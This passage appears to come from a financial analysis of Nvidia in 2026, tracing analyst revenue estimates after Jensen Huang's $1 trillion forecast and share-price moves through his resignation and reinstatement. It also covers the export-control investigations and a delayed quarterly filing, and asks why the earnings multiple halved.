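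The $1.2 trillion estimate includes Groq racks and Rubin Ultra, which the forecast excluded, so it is weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems. If those products brought in more than $200 billion in fiscal 2028, sales of Blackwell and ordinary Rubin chips would fall short of $1 trillion. That could happen if customers move quickly to Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027. Nvidia would then miss the forecast only in a narrow sense, since the same customers would be spending the money on a newer Nvidia chip.

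Simon Leopold of Raymond James has the best claim to having foreseen this, because his March estimate of about $1.3 trillion in data-center revenue almost exactly matches what Nvidia's guidance now implies. Even if the total proves correct, he may be wrong about how much of it comes from Rubin Ultra and the Groq racks.

### What moved analysts' estimates

Huang's keynote changed estimates for fiscal 2027 much less than the quarterly results did. Visible Alpha's consensus for data-center revenue that year shows this most clearly. The last published consensus figure in the table is from August 24, so the final two rows are calculated, one from the quarterly consensus just before the November results and the other from Nvidia's reported sales and guidance.

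| Date | Data-center revenue, fiscal 2027 | Change | Main news in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | $311.0 billion | – | – |
| March | $336.7 billion | +$25.7 billion | February results |
| May 14 | $343.4 billion | +$6.7 billion | The keynote, and higher spending plans at hyperscalers |
| August 24 | $368.8 billion | +$25.4 billion | May results |
| Mid-November, before results | about $382 billion | +$13 billion | August results |
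| After the November results | about $394 billion | +$12 billion | November results |

The estimate has risen by about $83 billion since February, with less than a tenth of that increase coming in the two months after the keynote. Huang's forecast doesn't explain all of the rise in those two months, because hyperscalers were also raising their capital spending plans. However, the March figure may already include some early reactions to the keynote.

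When Nvidia beats expectations for a quarter, analysts raise their estimates for the year by much more than the amount of the beat. In May, Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $75.2 billion, $2.4 billion above the Visible Alpha consensus. The estimate for the year then rose by $25.4 billion, and more than nine-tenths of that increase came from higher estimates for the remaining quarters. Nvidia's guidance explains much of this, since it gives analysts a new starting point for the next quarter.

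Fiscal 2028, the year Huang's forecast newly covered, is a fairer test of the keynote. Zacks' consensus estimate of Nvidia's total revenue for that year had risen by about $24 billion by mid-May. By late August, analysts expected roughly $570 billion, at least $79 billion more than in May, and the expected figure rose well above that after Nvidia issued guidance. Here too, most of the increase came after results and guidance.

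The effect of the forecast can't be fully separated from the effect of the results. An analyst who believed Huang in March but waited for a strong quarter before raising estimates would appear in the table as responding to results. The forecast had also already implied much of what the results confirmed. But if the forecast alone had persuaded analysts, they would have raised their 2027 estimates sooner, and they mostly did not.

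### The shares up to the October record

Nvidia's shares recovered from their March low and set a record in May. They closed at $223.47 on May 20, just before the first-quarter results, and were about 1% lower in late trading afterward, according to *Nvidia (NVDA) Q1 2027 Earnings Transcript* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had beaten expectations, raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share, and announced $80 billion of share buybacks. The response was flat, as it had been in March, evidently because investors had expected a good quarter.

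The shares then drifted down, and in July they were only about 7% above their March 16 close. Reports that month that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion of computing capacity for OpenAI caused some of the fall. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial wrote that Nvidia's market value fell by about $250 billion, and the annual cost of insuring its debt against default rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured. By late August the shares were back near their May level. Profit estimates had risen in the meantime, so the price had fallen from 20 times expected fiscal 2027 earnings to 17 times, by Otto's figures.

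The shares responded more clearly to the growth forecast of August 26, rising more than 4% in after-hours trading. The forecast added $120 billion to $130 billion to expected revenue for fiscal 2028. At Nvidia's usual profit margin, that meant about $70 billion in extra profit, or 1.4% of its market value of just over $5 trillion. If investors had expected every later year to improve by the same proportion, the shares should have risen by more than 20%. The actual rise was much closer to the value of the extra profit from fiscal 2028 alone.

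That comparison probably overstates their doubts, because some investors had expected more than the published consensus. Gerut reports that private forecasts for the October quarter ranged from $105 billion to $108 billion, and Nvidia's guidance only matched the top of that range. But the response fits the view that investors were more confident in sales through 2027 than in sales after that.

The shares reached a record high on October 6, according to *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (Inquisitr, 2026). The high was presumably $243.37, which *Jensen Huang Testifies Before Congress With NVIDIA Down 31% in a Month* (Jadeja, 2026) gives as the peak of the past year. At that price, the company was worth about $5.9 trillion and the shares were 33% above their close on March 16, the day of the keynote.

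### The fall, and Huang's resignation

The decline began before anyone was discussing Huang's departure. Jadeja reports that the shares had lost 31% in the month to November 30, which puts them at roughly $215 at the end of October, already about 11% below the record. They then fell much faster:

| Date | Share price | Change from March 16 close |
|---|---|---|
| March 16 | $183.22 | – |
| May 20 | $223.47 | +22% |
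| October high | $243.37 | +33% |
| End of October | about $215 | +17% |
| November 11 | $173.73 | –5% |
| November 12 | $166.19 | –9% |
| November 17 | $156.14 | –15% |
| November 20 | $125.53 | –31% |
| End of November | $150.49 | –18% |
| December 4 | about $139 | –24% |

On November 8, after press coverage, Nvidia's board opened an investigation into Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American officials accuse her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang admitted being unfaithful to his wife and resigned as president, chief executive and director on November 12. The company gave no reason, according to Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*.

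The affair mattered to investors partly because congressional committees were investigating whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China despite American export controls. If chips did reach China, Nvidia could face penalties and tighter rules on its sales elsewhere in Asia.

Colette Kress, finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. The board named the investor Harvey Jones as its first chairman and began looking for a permanent chief executive. The shares fell 12% to 14% at the open on November 12 but were down about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) gives a closing price of $166.19, down 4.3%. Investors had already priced in much of the bad news, as the previous day's close was 29% below the October high.

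Five days later, Kress reported the best quarter in Nvidia's history and raised the growth forecast. The shares rose a little over 2% in after-hours trading. But on that evening's call, Jones said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, and the shares fell 20% over the next three trading days. At a share price of $125.53, the company was worth about $3 trillion, roughly half its value in early October.

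President Trump then called for Huang's return, and on November 23 the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was satisfied that he posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to Huamani and Madhani (2026) in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Kress went back to being only finance chief.

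The shares were up about 34% at midday, and the S&P 500 was up 5%. Dan Ives, who was enthusiastic about the March forecast and now runs his own firm, said the board "had no choice". Some investors had feared that without Huang, Nvidia's investments and its support for the rest of the industry could weaken or collapse. That fear matters for the $1 trillion forecast because part of the demand behind it comes from companies that Nvidia helps to finance and that Huang had courted himself.

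The shares lost part of this gain. They ended the month at $150.49, 20% above their low but still below their price on the day of the November results.

### The late quarterly report

Investors were unsure in early December how much the investigations mattered. On December 1, Huang gave a closed-door interview to House committees, Nvidia released new AI models, and the shares rose 2.7%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) quoted Luke Lango, a technology analyst, who thought that "sellers are running out of ammunition". The shares fell more than 3% the next day, after lawmakers said Huang had not convinced them. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) that investors had "basically decided to give Jensen a pass" but that lawmakers and regulators had not.

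On December 3, Huang told a Senate committee that he had not disclosed the affair to the board, and acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The next day, Nvidia announced that it would miss the deadline for its 10-Q, the detailed quarterly report that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The shares fell 7.8% that day, mostly on an earlier news report that a delay was likely. They lost another 3.5% after hours, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026) gives a price of $139.58 at noon, when the shares were down 7.3%, so they must have closed just under $139.

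Nvidia attributed the delay to a material weakness, a flaw in a company's controls serious enough that a significant accounting error could go unnoticed. It said senior managers had set the wrong tone and failed to report relationships as its rules require. It also withdrew its earlier assurance that its financial controls were effective and its auditor's report on them.

This is the one development that could undermine the sales record, since every figure for fiscal 2027 comes from Nvidia's own accounts. So far there is no sign that it has. Nvidia said the weakness had not caused any misstatement in its published results. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought that "appears to remove the bigger risk". But the company is re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan, including how it accounted for them. It also missed a deadline in 2006 and later had to restate several years of results. Those errors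 concerned stock options rather than sales, so they are only a mild warning. Nvidia expects to file by December 9.

### Half the multiple

Nvidia's share prices from March and December are comparable because the company did not split its shares in between. A two-for-one split, for example, would have halved the price without changing the value of anyone's holding. Dividing net income by earnings per share gives 24.2 billion shares for the October quarter ($65.3 billion ÷ $2.70), compared with 24.5 billion a year earlier. Buybacks account for the slight fall. Dividends were too small to affect the comparison.

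Nvidia's share price had fallen 15% from its close on the day of the keynote by November 17, and 24% by December 4. The S&P 500 rose 9% between March 16 and December 4, when it closed at 7,297, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). These figures exclude dividends.

Since March, expected earnings and the multiple have moved sharply in opposite directions. The last two rows below both use the November consensus for fiscal 2028, because no separate figure is available for the end of October. Analysts had probably not raised their estimates quite that far by then, so the October multiple may be a little low.

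| Date | Expected earnings per share, 2027 | Multiple | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | $10.69 | 17.1 | $183.22 |
| End of October | $15.85 | 13.6 | about $215 |
| December 4 | $15.85 | 8.8 | about $139 |

Expected earnings rose 48% and the price-to-earnings multiple fell 49%. At the earlier multiple of 17.1, the shares would have been at about $271.

### Why did the shares fall while sales rose?

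The multiple fell in two stages, probably for different reasons. Between March and the end of October, it slipped from about 17 to 14 while the share price rose, so investors were paying for some but not all of the extra profit. The doubts about customers' finances, competition and the years after 2027 would produce this kind of decline, and it happened before the scandal.

From the end of October, the multiple dropped from about 14 to 9 in five weeks. The timing suggests that the cause was Huang and the investigations. The best evidence is the week of the November results, when the shares lost 20% after the board had ruled out Huang's return, then regained most of the loss once the board changed its mind. That week was close to an experiment, because nothing about Nvidia's chips, customers or sales changed between the Friday and the Monday.

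Yet Huang's absence cannot fully explain the fall in the multiple, which did not recover when he returned. At the end of November the shares were still 13% below their price on the eve of his resignation and 30% below their price a month earlier. The risk from the investigations remained. The SEC is looking into Nvidia's disclosures and accounting, and the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company over chip smuggling. S&P Global Ratings put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade, citing weak oversight by the board.

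Nvidia lost about $1.8 trillion in market value between the end of October and December 4. That is seven years of earnings at the October quarter's rate of profit, far more than any plausible fine, so penalties alone could hardly justify the fall. Investors must have feared a lasting loss of business, for instance from stricter rules on sales in Asia, or become more pessimistic about AI for other reasons, or both.

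Investors had other reasons to be pessimistic, but a general loss of faith in AI spending does not explain Nvidia's low valuation, because it would have hurt Nvidia's competitors about as much. Jadeja puts AMD at 26 times forward earnings and Broadcom at 16, against roughly 10 for Nvidia. Oracle did fall to its lowest price in more than three years after the news on December 4 that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, and CoreWeave and Nebius dropped too. But the cloud industry's backlog of unfilled contracts has grown to $2.5 trillion, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

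Interest rates may account for part of the decline. The yield on ten-year American government bonds was 5.08% on December 2, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate the following week. When safe bonds pay more, investors demand a higher return from shares. In the valuation formula used earlier, raising the required return from 10% to 11% lowers the March price by about 15%. But higher rates tend to lower share prices generally, and the S&P 500 had risen since March, so rates cannot explain why Nvidia did so much worse than the index.

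The scandal and its legal consequences are therefore the most likely cause of most of the fall since October. They provide little evidence about whether customers will buy $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips. The earlier fall in the multiple, from 17 to about 14, is a better measure of investors' view of Nvidia's long-term prospects. It suggests that investors were not convinced the profits would last, even after sales nearly doubled in a year.
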